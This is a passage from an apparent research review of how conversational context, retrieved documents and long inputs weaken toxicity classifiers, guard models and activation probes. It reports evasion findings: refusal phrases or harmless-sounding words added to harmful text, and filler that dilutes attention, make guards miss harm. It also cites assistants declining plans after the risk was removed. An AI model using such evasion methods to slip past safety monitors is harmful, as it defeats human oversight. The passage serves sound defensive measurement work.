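The SVM receives all the turns as one collection of words, so it cannot distinguish "stupid" in the target message from "stupid" in an earlier user message or a chatbot reply. The users' messages average only about five to seven words, so a few more turns can easily outweigh them. BERT's stability depends on the labels. Its score fell from 87.9 to 84.5 as turns were added when it was measured against the separate judgements of individual annotators instead of the majority vote.

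Dinan and colleagues found the same weakness in fastText, a classifier that averages the vectors of all the words in its input. Adding context lowered its F1 on offensive replies from 37.1 to 23.6. Context raised BERT's F1 from 56.8 to 60.5 when the dialogue was entered as one continuous text, and from 59.0 to 66.4 when an extra signal marked which words belonged to the reply. Marking the boundary therefore seems worth the small effort.

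Dinan and colleagues also collected their messages in a way that favoured context. They showed crowd-workers the start of a friendly chat and asked for an offensive next line that two message-only classifiers would pass as safe. After a chat partner mentioned a love of reading, one worker wrote, "reading the menu doesnt count". The collection has 3,000 such replies and 27,000 safe ones from ordinary chats. Only 1.6% of the offensive replies contain profanity, so the collection is a good test of whether a classifier can use context but a poor guide to a forum where most abuse is explicit. Different people wrote the safe and the offensive replies, and a worker who joins a chat halfway may write a line that fits it badly. A classifier could then learn to detect the poor fit instead of the insult.

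Even on these messages, the gain from context depends on how strong the message-only classifier is. Anuchitanukul and colleagues trained their own classifiers on nearly the same data. BERT reached an F1 of 0.661 from the reply alone, about as high as Dinan's best result with context. Joining the context to the reply lowered the score to 0.614, and the best of three designs that encode the context separately reached 0.662. Their data has somewhat fewer safe replies, which makes a high F1 a little easier to reach with or without context. Dinan's group also trained on several other collections of offensive text at once, which may have weakened their message-only classifier.

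The disagreement in Alharthi and colleagues' Twitter experiments is mostly about what counts as context. The table shows F1 for their four classifiers. Logistic regression also uses a weighted sum of features, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Classifier | Reply text only | Reply and parent text | Best combination of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
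| SVM | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Adding the parent tweet's text alone lowered three of the scores and left BERT's unchanged. The gains appeared only with extra features such as sentiment scores and word counts, many of which describe the reply itself. The random forest relied most on the reply's negative-sentiment score and length. A fair baseline would have included the reply's features, since computing them doesn't require the parent tweet.

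The way the replies were labeled makes the parent even less likely to help. Alharthi and colleagues took the labels from Perspective and checked them by hand. Perspective probably scored the replies without their parents, and if so, any drop in accuracy from adding the parent is due entirely to distraction.

Dencker and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison. Their annotators read each reply with its parent, and the researchers trained four multilingual encoders with and without the parent's text. The annotators also recorded whether the reply agreed with the parent, which can't be judged without seeing the parent. The table gives F1 for hateful replies and overall F1 for agreement.

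| Encoder | Hate, reply only | Hate, parent added | Agreement, reply only | Agreement, parent added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| mmBERT-base | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The agreement scores are a check on the method. If the parent barely helps an encoder judge whether a reply agrees with it, then a lack of improvement on hate speech is little evidence of whether context matters there. With about 5,900 training pairs, the encoders may not have learned to compare two texts. Truncation does not explain the result, because the pairs average 84 tokens and the limit was 512.

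An average score can also hide a drop on one task. When mmBERT was given the parent, its mean F1 over all three tasks, including detecting constructive replies, rose from 0.790 to 0.793, but its F1 for hate fell from 0.55 to 0.37. An operator who looked only at the mean would have chosen the version that scored much worse on hate. The size of that fall is uncertain because the validation set had only about 230 hateful replies and the scores come without error margins.

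Context seems to help more when it supplies a missing fact, such as whom a comment is about. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) collects several earlier results. Gao and Huang raised F1 by 5 points by adding usernames and the titles of the news articles being discussed. Markov and Daelemans gained 6 points in identifying the targets of hateful Facebook comments by adding previous replies. Pérez and colleagues added article titles and earlier comments, and gained 2 points in deciding whether a comment was hateful but 6 in sorting hate speech into several classes. A headline can show who "they" are in a comment, which helps more with identifying the target than with detecting hostility.

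### Test sets in which context matters

Anuchitanukul and colleagues show that a small overall improvement can mask a much larger one on comments that need context. In one of their datasets, made up of Reddit comments, annotators marked the abusive comments they could not judge without context. The best context-aware design raised F1 only from 0.511 to 0.525 over the whole test set of 5,307 comments, but from 0.562 to 0.681 on the 356 marked comments. Because all the marked comments are abusive, no false alarms are possible and F1 converts directly into unsafe recall, which rose from 39% to 52%.

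A classifier that flags everything would score 100% on a test set of only abusive comments, so the set needs just as many messages that context makes harmless. Matched pairs provide both. *DailySafe* (2026) uses such pairs to test chat assistants, not classifiers. In 60 cases, the researchers edited one earlier message from the user so that a risk either remained or disappeared, and left the final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies unchanged. In one case, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high.

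Four assistants supported the user's plan in 3% to 17% of trials when the risk was present, and in 71% to 85% when the edit had removed it. Current large models can evidently use a decisive fact from an earlier turn, at least in short, carefully built cases. They still did not support the plan in 15% to 29% of the trials without the risk.

Matched pairs give a harm classifier a clear baseline of 50%. The target message is identical in both versions, so a classifier that ignores the context must give both the same verdict and will get exactly half of them right. Any accuracy above that must come from the context. But pairs don't measure how often such cases occur in real traffic, or how often context causes errors on messages that are easy to judge alone. A developer can estimate a from pairs, estimate s and b from a random sample of traffic, and put all three into the break-even formula.

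## Checking training data and learned shortcuts

The break-even formula takes as given b, the share of verdicts that context turns from right to wrong. To reduce b, a developer has to find out why context causes these errors. One likely cause is that the classifier was never trained on inputs where role labels, other speakers and pasted documents surround the target message.

The other likely cause is that the classifier learned to rely on a cue that now appears in the context instead of the message it is classifying. Suppose nearly all the training examples with swearing were labeled abusive, as they were when Menini's annotators saw only the tweet. A user writes, "This fucking printer has jammed again," and then, "Can you send me the file?" A classifier that receives both lines may flag the second because of a word in the first. Mentions of ethnic or religious groups can mislead it in the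 same way. Cues for harmless text cause the opposite error. If encyclopedic prose appeared only in harmless training examples, the classifier may miss a dangerous request that follows an encyclopedia article.

### Five guard models and harmless Wikipedia passages

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues) measures how much harmless text disturbs guard models. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the question before the chatbot answers. A guard model that runs after retrieval also receives these passages.

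The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven public benchmarks. For each query, they used a keyword search to pick five passages of at least 1,000 characters from English Wikipedia, then used a template to place the passages before the query. The five guard models were Meta's Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two sizes of gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model that the researchers prompted to act as a guard. In the input check, the guards classified each query with and without the passages. For the output check, eight chatbots first generated 54,179 replies. The guards then classified each reply twice, once after the query alone and once after the query with its passages.

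Their main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = items whose verdict changes when the passages are added / all items.

Calculating it requires no labels. With labels, the flips divide into negative flips and positive flips, in which a wrong verdict becomes right.

| Check | Items | Average flip rate | Negative share of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | 6,795 | 10.9% (3% to 24% by guard) | 72% |
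| Replies to harmful queries | 54,179 | 8.4% (5% to 15% by guard) | 64% of 150 checked by hand |
| Harmless queries | 1,569 | About 14% | 33% |

On the harmful queries, the average false-negative rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. With a flip rate of 10.9%, this implies that the passages made about 9.1% of the verdicts wrong and corrected about 1.8%. Llama Guard 4 did worst, catching roughly 190 fewer of every 1,000 harmful queries. About 24% of its verdicts changed, nine in ten of them from right to wrong.

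Random flips alone can produce a high negative share. If a guard is right about 80% of harmful queries and its verdicts flip at random, 80% of the flips will be negative, because most verdicts were right to begin with. On the harmless queries, though, two thirds of the flips were corrections, and the false-positive rate fell. Random flipping would produce that result only if the guards had started by misjudging most of the harmless queries. The passages probably push verdicts towards "safe", so guards miss more harmful queries but wrongly flag fewer harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate informational text with safety, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated. They recorded only verdicts, not scores, so it is unclear how much of the loss a lower threshold for flagging harm would recover.

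The output check is less clear. Nobody had labelled the replies, so the researchers read 30 flips per guard. The share of negative flips ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. It was 64% overall, but with only 150 flips that figure could easily be off by eight points. The researchers also read 50 flips on replies to harmless queries, and 46.5% of the combined 200 verdicts had moved from "safe" to "unsafe". The passages made the output guards less reliable but didn't consistently push them toward either verdict.

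One passage was enough to cause most of the flips. The smaller gpt-oss model's output flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, and the other guards' rates rose by at most 1.5 points. But extra passages made some guards' errors more one-sided. The negative share for Llama Guard 4's input check rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. The passages' topic mattered less. Replacing the related passages with random ones lowered the output flip rate of four guards by 1.4 to 2.6 points. In the input check, it lowered the rate for three guards and raised it for two.

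If neither the amount of text nor its topic explains most flips, the format is an obvious possible cause, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. The template adds an instruction and the headings "Documents" and "Question", and the researchers compared it only with the bare query. A run with the template and no passages would have shown how many flips the template causes by itself. In the input check, the passages also became part of the user's message, which the guard was instructed to judge.

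Two general remedies helped little. The first was setting the larger gpt-oss model to reason at length, which lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. The smaller model ran out of tokens before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases. The second remedy was a revised prompt that warned the guard about retrieved passages and told it to ignore them. This lowered the flip rate for all five output guards and three of the five input guards, but for four of the input guards, a larger share of the remaining flips was negative, which the flip rate alone doesn't show.

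### Classifiers trained on single messages

A guard model has at least read long documents before its safety training. A toxicity classifier trained on isolated comments is less prepared for conversations, and further training on conversations may not fully make up the difference. To study this, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) built DiaSafety, described in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, a dataset of about 11,500 message-reply pairs in which every unsafe reply looks harmless by itself. For example, "I think so" is unsafe as an answer to a racist generalisation. The table gives macro F1 in per cent. Detoxify is an open-source toxicity classifier, and RoBERTa is an encoder similar to BERT.

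| Classifier | Reply only | Message and reply |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 40.1 | 59.3 |
| Perspective | 40.8 | 58.3 |
| Dinan and colleagues' classifier | – | 59.3 |
| Detoxify, fine-tuned on DiaSafety | – | 79.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on DiaSafety | – | 85.7 |

Random guessing scores 50.8. The scores for each class suggest that Detoxify and Perspective gain less from context than they seem to. With context, Detoxify's F1 on unsafe replies rose from 9.9 to 56.9, but its F1 on safe replies fell from 70.4 to 61.7. Sun and colleagues point out that some messages contain the toxic words that the unsafe reply agrees with, so the gain may come from reacting to those words, as it may have with rude parent comments on Wikipedia.

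The last two rows compare different starting points. Detoxify is a RoBERTa model already trained on a large collection of toxic comments. After fine-tuning on DiaSafety, it did worse than a RoBERTa model without that earlier training. Sun and colleagues conclude that training on single messages interferes with learning to detect harm that depends on context. The starting point doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because the better score comes from five classifiers working together, one for each category of harm, and that design gives a small advantage by itself.

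They offer a related explanation for the poor result of Dinan's classifier, which did see context in training. If most unsafe replies in the training data are recognisable without the context, a classifier can do well by ignoring it. So the training data must include some conversations that are impossible to judge from the target message alone.

Even DiaSafety doesn't fully meet that standard. When the task was to name the category of harm, F1 was 84.0 with the message and 70.6 without it. For unauthorised medical advice, F1 was 90.9 with the reply alone. Software had found the unsafe replies in that category by looking for phrases that give medical advice, so a classifier could score well by learning the software's rule.

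Anuchitanukul and colleagues show how much a classifier's performance depends on how it receives the context. They gave BERT the same conversations as one joined text, as an input pair, and through their three designs that encode the context separately. These are the F1 scores on the toxic class for four of their datasets.

| Dataset | Target only | Joined text | Input pair | Best separate design |
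|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile chats with bots | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.747 | 0.765 |
| Hate speech on Reddit | 0.803 | 0.669 | 0.799 | 0.811 |
| Hate speech on Gab | 0.906 | 0.842 | 0.907 | 0.911 |
| Abuse on Reddit | 0.511 | 0.478 | 0.509 | 0.525 |

Joining the texts lowered F1 on every dataset, by 0.13 on the Reddit hate speech. The researchers blame truncation, but that seems unlikely. The joined input apparently started with the target, followed by the conversation in reverse order, so truncation would have removed the oldest turns first. The Reddit inputs also averaged only about 190 words, well within BERT's limit. Supplying the same text as an input pair lowered F1 very little, which suggests that joining the texts did harm mainly by obscuring where the target ended, although the different order of the turns may also have contributed. The separate designs beat the target-only model by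 0.005 to 0.017. The best design varied by dataset, so choosing the best one afterwards exaggerates even these small gains.

The same group tried to break the link between profanity and the toxic label with synthetic training data. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to write harmless tweets with swear words, toxic tweets without them, and toxic context for tweets that had been harmless. They did not check the labels by hand. They tested on the Menini tweets and on the subset whose label changes with context.

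| Training data | F1, all tweets | F1, label-changing tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Real tweets | 0.413 | 0.220 |
| Real tweets, plus synthetic toxic context | 0.425 | 0.264 |
| Synthetic examples only | 0.237 | 0.449 |
| Flagging every tweet | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The last row gives a baseline for comparison: the score from flagging every tweet as toxic, calculated from the share of toxic tweets in each test set. With the added context, the classifier improved on the label-changing tweets but still did slightly worse than this baseline. The classifier trained only on synthetic examples did much better on those tweets but fell below the baseline on ordinary ones. Its training data contained only exceptions, and it seems to have replaced one shortcut with the opposite one.

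### How cues get into the training data

Shortcuts usually come from the way people collect or generate examples. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes three in data for teaching AI agents to resist malicious instructions. Attack examples are full of stock phrases that harmless examples lack. The attacks also tend to come at the end of the input, where tool outputs appear. Finally, attack examples over-represent security-related tasks, so an ordinary request to check a user's permissions resembles an attack. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which concerns training chatbots to refuse, adds formatting to the list and explains that models learn such cues first because they are simple and predict the label well. The error on the training data is then already low, so further training does little to teach the model what the user intends.

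A word count can reveal many of these cues. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, scored each word w against each label y by their local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) ).

The score is high when a word is common and its presence makes the label more likely. Suppose half the training prompts are harmless. If "what" appears in 10% of prompts and 90% of those are harmless, it scores 0.09 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.053. A word that appears in one prompt per thousand, always a harmless one, scores only 0.0007. The measure therefore gives higher scores to the cues that a classifier has more opportunity to learn.

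In the training data of WildGuard, a widely used guard model, the top five items for the harmless label were the question mark, "I", "what", "how" and "can". The harmless prompts were mostly questions, while the harmful ones were mostly commands such as "write" or "create". The guards had learned such associations: meaningless lists of words associated with harm triggered more false alarms as the lists grew, but lists of random words did not. Appending words associated with harmlessness to harmful prompts made the guards miss more of them. Out of 683 harmful prompts, another guard, NemoGuard, missed 135, compared with about 40 implied by its recall on the unmodified benchmark. WildGuard's misses rose from about 5 to 20. These experiments covered only single prompts, but earlier turns in a conversation also contain many question marks, which could have a similar effect.

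A classifier that judges a chatbot's replies can learn to treat refusals as a cue that a reply is harmless. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. Of its 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. This pattern arises because developers get harmless replies from models that refuse and harmful replies from models that don't. But a reply can open with an apology and then give the dangerous instructions.

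Adding a refusal phrase to harmful replies made WildGuard miss up to 38% of the harmful replies in the test. The two guards trained on GR-Train missed 22% and 16%. Two guards trained on Aegis2, a dataset with more varied safe replies, missed about 5%, hardly more than with neutral sentences added instead. The guards also differ in other ways, so these results don't prove that the training data caused the difference, but the audit did predict the order correctly. The same cue can appear in a conversation without tampering when a chatbot refuses at first and then complies after the user rephrases. Feng and colleagues placed the phrases only inside the reply, so the effect of a refusal several turns earlier still needs testing.

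Activation probes have the same weakness, although they read a model's internal states. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. A language model wrote the training examples. The first examples relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers varied the situations and styles and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify too easily. Even after these changes, phrases such as "minor wound" could still lower the score in a dangerous situation.

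About 100 handwritten test cases exposed further errors. The probe flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and stopped flagging it once the researchers removed "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona travel plan. Such errors may happen because the probe gives every token a score and a weight, then bases its verdict on the weighted average of the scores. In one example, "jammer" had a high score, but the largest weights went to "research" and "purposes", which had low scores, and the probe did not flag the text. McKenzie and colleagues chose these cases to find failures and report no rates, so it is unclear how often such errors occur.

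*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports a more extreme result, in which removing telltale vocabulary lowered the AUC of safety probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the remaining text still carried a strong cue, but the probes usually scored harmful text as safer than harmless text.

A classifier can also learn which dataset a text came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets, several of which are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of those sources is enough to predict the label. With ordinary cross-validation, in which training and test examples come from the same sources, the AUC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others. Many monitors will receive emails as context, and the test included a collection of ordinary office emails. Accuracy on these was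 99.2% when the training data included emails from the same source and 82.6% when it did not, which means false alarms on about one harmless email in six.

Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause this gap. Removing the 14 dataset-specific features he identified changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. Holding out a dataset is still a good test because it estimates how well a classifier will perform on a source absent from its training data.

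### Tests that separate the causes

To find out which cause is responsible, a developer can take messages whose labels do not depend on context and change one thing at a time. Each message needs two versions with the same label, one with a swear word and one without. The table shows invented results for 200 harmful and 200 harmless messages.

| Input | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|
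| Message alone | 170 | 10 |
| Conversation template, no earlier turns | 168 | 10 |
| Template and small talk | 164 | 9 |
| Template and an encyclopedic passage | 136 | 4 |
| Small talk, swear word in the message | 182 | 50 |
| Small talk, swear word moved into it | 180 | 46 |

Adding the empty template changes only the formatting. Here detections fall by two, so the format is not the main problem. A large drop at this step would mean that the classifier had too little training on that layout.

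When small talk is then added as neutral text, the classifier misses four more harmful inputs. With the encyclopedic passage, which should be the same length, it misses 28 more than with small talk, which suggests that it has learned to associate that tone with harmlessness. If both kinds of text had reduced detections equally, the next step would be to vary the length, because inputs of thousands of words can reduce detections by themselves. The passage also reduced false alarms from 9 to 4, so the developer should compare the scores as well as the verdicts. If the AUC has not dropped, a lower threshold for inputs with retrieved documents may be enough.

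The last two rows test whether the classifier separates the target message from the surrounding conversation. It flags 50 harmless messages when the swear word is in the message and 46 when the word is in the small talk. If it were judging only the target message, moving the word would bring the number back to about 9, so it is reacting to the word wherever it appears. The same test works for identity terms, refusals and any other cue found with the word count.

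The tests need a noise estimate, which the experiment by She and colleagues lacks. Some verdicts lie so close to the threshold that any edit will change them. Making a trivial wording change to each message, without adding context, shows how many verdicts to expect to flip for this reason alone. A second reader should also confirm that none of the added texts changes a message's correct label.

Another useful check is to shuffle the words of the input, which keeps the vocabulary but removes most of the meaning. If the guard's score barely changes, it depends mostly on which words appear. Tasawong and colleagues used this check to estimate how much of a guard's score comes from vocabulary.

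### Matching the repair to the cause

If the format is the problem, the classifier needs training examples in the format it will receive, with a clear marker where the target begins. A small number may help a good deal. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with as few as 32 labelled examples of the kind of data the probes would monitor, and with more examples the probes outperformed a large prompted language model. *UniGuard* rewrites training data into several forms, including records of AI agents at work. It uses an uncensored model to write these versions because ordinary models refuse to. A developer who copies the method should have the same model write the harmless versions too. Otherwise the guard may learn to recognise that model's writing, much as WildGuard learned to recognise refusals.

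If a cue misleads the classifier, the training data should include that cue with both labels, in both the context and the message being classified. For example, swearing could appear in the context before a harmless message, and an encyclopedic passage before a harmful one. *The Illusion of Intent* recommends pairs of prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in intent. The synthetic tweets show the risk of using too many such examples, so they should supplement ordinary ones, and the developer should test on both.

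Suppressing a cue in a finished classifier is quicker, but it can turn some correct verdicts into wrong ones. Tasawong and colleagues subtracted the estimated effect of harm-related words from WildGuard's scores. Subtracting the full estimate raised precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%, because those words had also helped the guard catch real harm. Feng and colleagues had better results with a more targeted method. They searched each guard's network for the components that made it respond to refusal phrases, and switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of them without retraining. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while F1 on unmodified replies dropped by only 0.3 points.

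Sun and colleagues suggest using a separate classifier for each task. A single-message classifier checks the reply first, and a second classifier, trained on context-dependent harm, checks whatever passes. Each classifier then receives the kind of input it was trained on. But the second classifier can only add flags, so if the first wrongly flags "Put it in his coffee before he sits down", the second can't use the context about the bet to clear it.

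## Measuring how length weakens detection

The five Wikipedia passages that disrupted guard models' judgments in the retrieval experiments added roughly a thousand words to each query. Long chats and the records of AI agents can be many times longer than that. For *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues took labelled harmful and harmless samples from 17 public benchmarks and hid them in neutral Wikipedia text, creating inputs of up to 32,768 words.

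The inputs came in eight lengths, starting at 256 words and doubling each time. The sample appeared at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. The researchers discarded any filler passage that any of several guards flagged as unsafe. This produced 17,600 harmful and 12,800 harmless inputs, some of them users' prompts and others chatbots' replies.

The evaluation covered 13 guards in 15 configurations. Two versions of Qwen3Guard count twice because they can also answer "controversial", which the strict setting treats as harmful and the loose setting as harmless. The table gives unsafe recall for some configurations, and its last column gives the share of harmless samples that the guard passed.

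| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Harmless passed, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | 73% | 61% | 44% | 31% | 23% | 87% to 88% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% | 81% to 80% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% | 85% to 95% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, loose | 57% | 44% | 39% | 31% | 10% | 96% to 99% |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 64% | 47% | 17% | 22% | 25% | 92% to 85% |
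| ShieldGemma | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 96% to 100% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 84% to 57% |

Mean unsafe recall fell by 50 points, or about seven points for each doubling of length, while the share of harmless samples passed hardly changed. gpt-oss-safeguard lost only 15 points, whereas WildGuard started slightly higher but caught almost no harmful samples at the longest length. At that length, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs were neither "safe" nor "unsafe" and so counted as wrong, which explains most of its errors on harmless samples. But nearly all of its readable answers to harmful samples were "safe", so fixing the output format would not restore detection.

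The mean score falls steadily with length, but some guards' scores don't. NemotronGuardV2 did worst at 4,096 words, then recovered eight points at longer lengths. A developer who tested it only at the shortest and longest lengths would have missed its weakest range.

Comparing Qwen3Guard's two settings gives a rough idea of how much detection a lower threshold could recover. At 256 words, the loose setting caught 57% of harmful samples and wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless ones. At 32,768 words, the strict setting had a similar false-positive rate, 4.8%, but caught only 33% of harmful samples. Part of the fall in the strict setting's detection rate, from 88% to 33%, is therefore a general drift towards "safe", which a lower threshold could offset. The rest is a loss of ability to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

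Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six guards with other kinds of filler, and recall fell each time. With filler from real conversations between users and chatbots, mean unsafe recall was 68.7% at 256 words, 44.0% at 2,048 and 27.3% at 32,768. It fell from 83.7% to 49.0% with computer code and from 71.7% to 38.7% with Chinese Wikipedia. In the earlier test with English Wikipedia, the same six guards' recall had fallen from about 79% to 29%. The repeated tests appear to use only about 50 harmful samples at each length, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the declines are much too large to be noise.

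### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler makes the input longer and reduces the share of it that is harmful. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues built a control that reaches the same length by repeating the harmful sample, so the whole input is harmful. They compared the two conditions on 13 configurations, leaving out Qwen3Guard's loose settings.

| Text around the harmful sample | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall |
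|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 51 points |
| Copies of the sample | 85.4% | 67.5% | 18 points |

Length alone therefore seems to reduce detection by about 18 points, and the researchers attribute most of the remaining 33 points to dilution. The control may understate the effect of length, because repeating a threat hundreds of times also gives the guard hundreds of chances to detect it.

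Longer inputs can make a model considerably less accurate even when they contain no distracting text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, a small Llama model could still recite the relevant text word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy dropped by 24.2%. Performance also fell when the researchers used blank space as filler, and even when they prevented the model from attending to the filler. The effect varied widely between models. On the multiple-choice problems, 30,000 blank tokens lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by one point and Claude 3.5's by about 68. These figures come from older models solving reasoning problems, so they don't apply to current guards, but they make it plausible that length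 alone could make a guard less accurate.

The control removes the filler's content as well as the dilution. The Wikipedia passages were harmless, coherent prose that several guards had already classified as safe, and such prose may push a verdict towards "safe" whatever its length. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) demonstrates this effect in detectors of prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a document to take over an AI system that reads it. When the same instruction was surrounded by up to 600 characters of text, a coherent harmless document lowered one detector's score, while meaningless padding of the same length raised it. The 33 points therefore probably combine dilution with the influence of harmless prose. A third condition, with meaningless padding, would help to separate the two.

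### How filler draws attention away from harmful text

Dilution follows from the way a language model weighs its input. Each layer of the model contains many attention heads, small components that decide how much each token contributes to the next step of the computation. A head gives token j a score z_j, called a logit, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k).

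This formula is called the softmax. The sum runs over every token in the input, so each added token reduces the weight on the others, even if its own score is low.

Suppose an input contains 50 harmful tokens, and a head gives each of them 20 times the weight of a filler token. Together they count as much as 1,000 filler tokens.

| Filler tokens | Share of attention on the harmful text |
|---|---|
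| 200 | 1,000 / 1,200 = 83% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 / 3,000 = 33% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 / 31,000 = 3% |

The head distinguishes harmful tokens from filler equally well in all three cases. A ratio of 20 corresponds to a difference of ln 20, or about 3.0, between the scores of a harmful token and a filler token. To keep 83% of its attention on the harmful tokens among 30,000 filler tokens, the head would need a ratio of 3,000, or a difference of about 8.0. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) derives the general rule that, in the worst case, the difference must grow with the logarithm of the input's length. It also finds that extra reasoning steps help little unless one of them first attends to the relevant text. This may be why reasoning did not protect two of the guards in *LongGuard*. GuardReasoner's recall fell from 88% to 45%, and NemotronReasoning's from 77% to 15%.

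The harmful text loses attention faster with some kinds of filler than others. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured these score differences in a Llama model that had to find the passage answering a question, looking at the attention heads that locate the passage. The difference was 7 to 10 when the filler was a few simple sentences repeated, and only 2 to 3 when it was passages on the same topic as the question. The ratio of 20 in the example therefore represents filler that closely resembles the text the head has to find. With a difference of 7, the harmful text would still get about 65% of the attention among 30,000 filler tokens.

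Chen and colleagues measured the share of attention going from the last token before the verdict to the harmful sample in six guards. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average share fell by a factor of three to five. That is far less than the example's factor of 26, although the inputs became 128 times as long. The guards evidently give harmful text extra attention, but not enough to stop its share from falling. The margin between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank in all six guards, and for several of them it turned negative on many harmful samples. When copies of the sample filled the input, neither attention nor the margin fell consistently.

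Across the 48 combinations of guard and length, after adjusting for length, the correlation between attention and the margin was 0.65, and the correlation between the margin and recall was 0.83. Because those combinations come from only six guards, general differences between the guards could explain part of both correlations. The researchers therefore also changed what the guards attended to and checked whether their verdicts changed.

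In one experiment on inputs of at least 8,192 words, researchers hid everything except the harmful sample and the guard's own template. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of random filler visible instead, the guards flagged only 24.0% of inputs. Both versions reduced the visible text by the same amount, so the gain came from keeping the harmful text. The guards still flagged some inputs in which the harmful sample was hidden, which suggests that some apparent detections in long inputs have little to do with that sample.

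The most active 5% of attention heads account for between 28% and 52% of all attention to the harmful sample, depending on the guard. Largely the same heads do this in the general-purpose models from which developers built the guards, and safety training strengthens them. Multiplying selected heads' attention to the harmful text by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads slightly lowered it. The selected heads clearly contribute to detection, but boosting them recovers much less than hiding the filler does.

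### Why one document can do most of the damage

*LongGuard* and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* cover mostly different lengths, which may explain why the first found a loss of seven points per doubling while the second found that a single retrieved passage caused most of the changed verdicts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* starts from the bare query and adds one to ten passages of at least 1,000 characters each, so one passage has at least about 170 words and ten have at least about 1,700. The shortest inputs in *LongGuard* have 256 words and usually contain filler already. Much of the first passage's effect therefore occurs below the lengths *LongGuard* tests, while a large part of the 50-point loss in *LongGuard* occurs in inputs much longer than ten passages.

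In *LongGuard* too, recall fell fastest per added word when the text was short. Mean recall dropped 12 points as length increased from 256 to 1,024 words, but only eight points over the last 16,384 words.

Recall can also fall while the flip rate stays the same. For example, at a flip rate of 10% on harmful queries, recall is unchanged if half of the flips are negative but falls by five points if three quarters are. Similarly, Llama Guard 3's flip rate hardly changed with the number of passages, but the negative share of its flips rose from 50% with one passage to 75% with ten.

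The position of the harmful text also matters. In the retrieval experiment, the query always came last, under its own heading. Chen and colleagues put the harmful text somewhere in the middle in three fifths of their samples, and guards do worse there. In prompts, recall was 7 points higher at the two ends than in the middle at 256 words, and 31 points higher at 16,384 words. An operator whose target message always comes last can therefore expect a smaller loss than the average suggests, but only up to some length. When the harmful text was at the end of a prompt, recall dropped from 55% at 16,384 words to 31% at 32,768. In chatbots' replies, recall was higher only for harmful text at the start.

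It is less clear whether text on the same topic lowers accuracy more than random text, though it seems to in question answering. In one test by Gao and colleagues, with 128,000-token inputs, replacing the first 10% of simple filler with on-topic passages caused 58% of the accuracy loss caused by replacing all of it. Removing some of those passages helped only about as much as removing the same amount of random text, until almost none were left.

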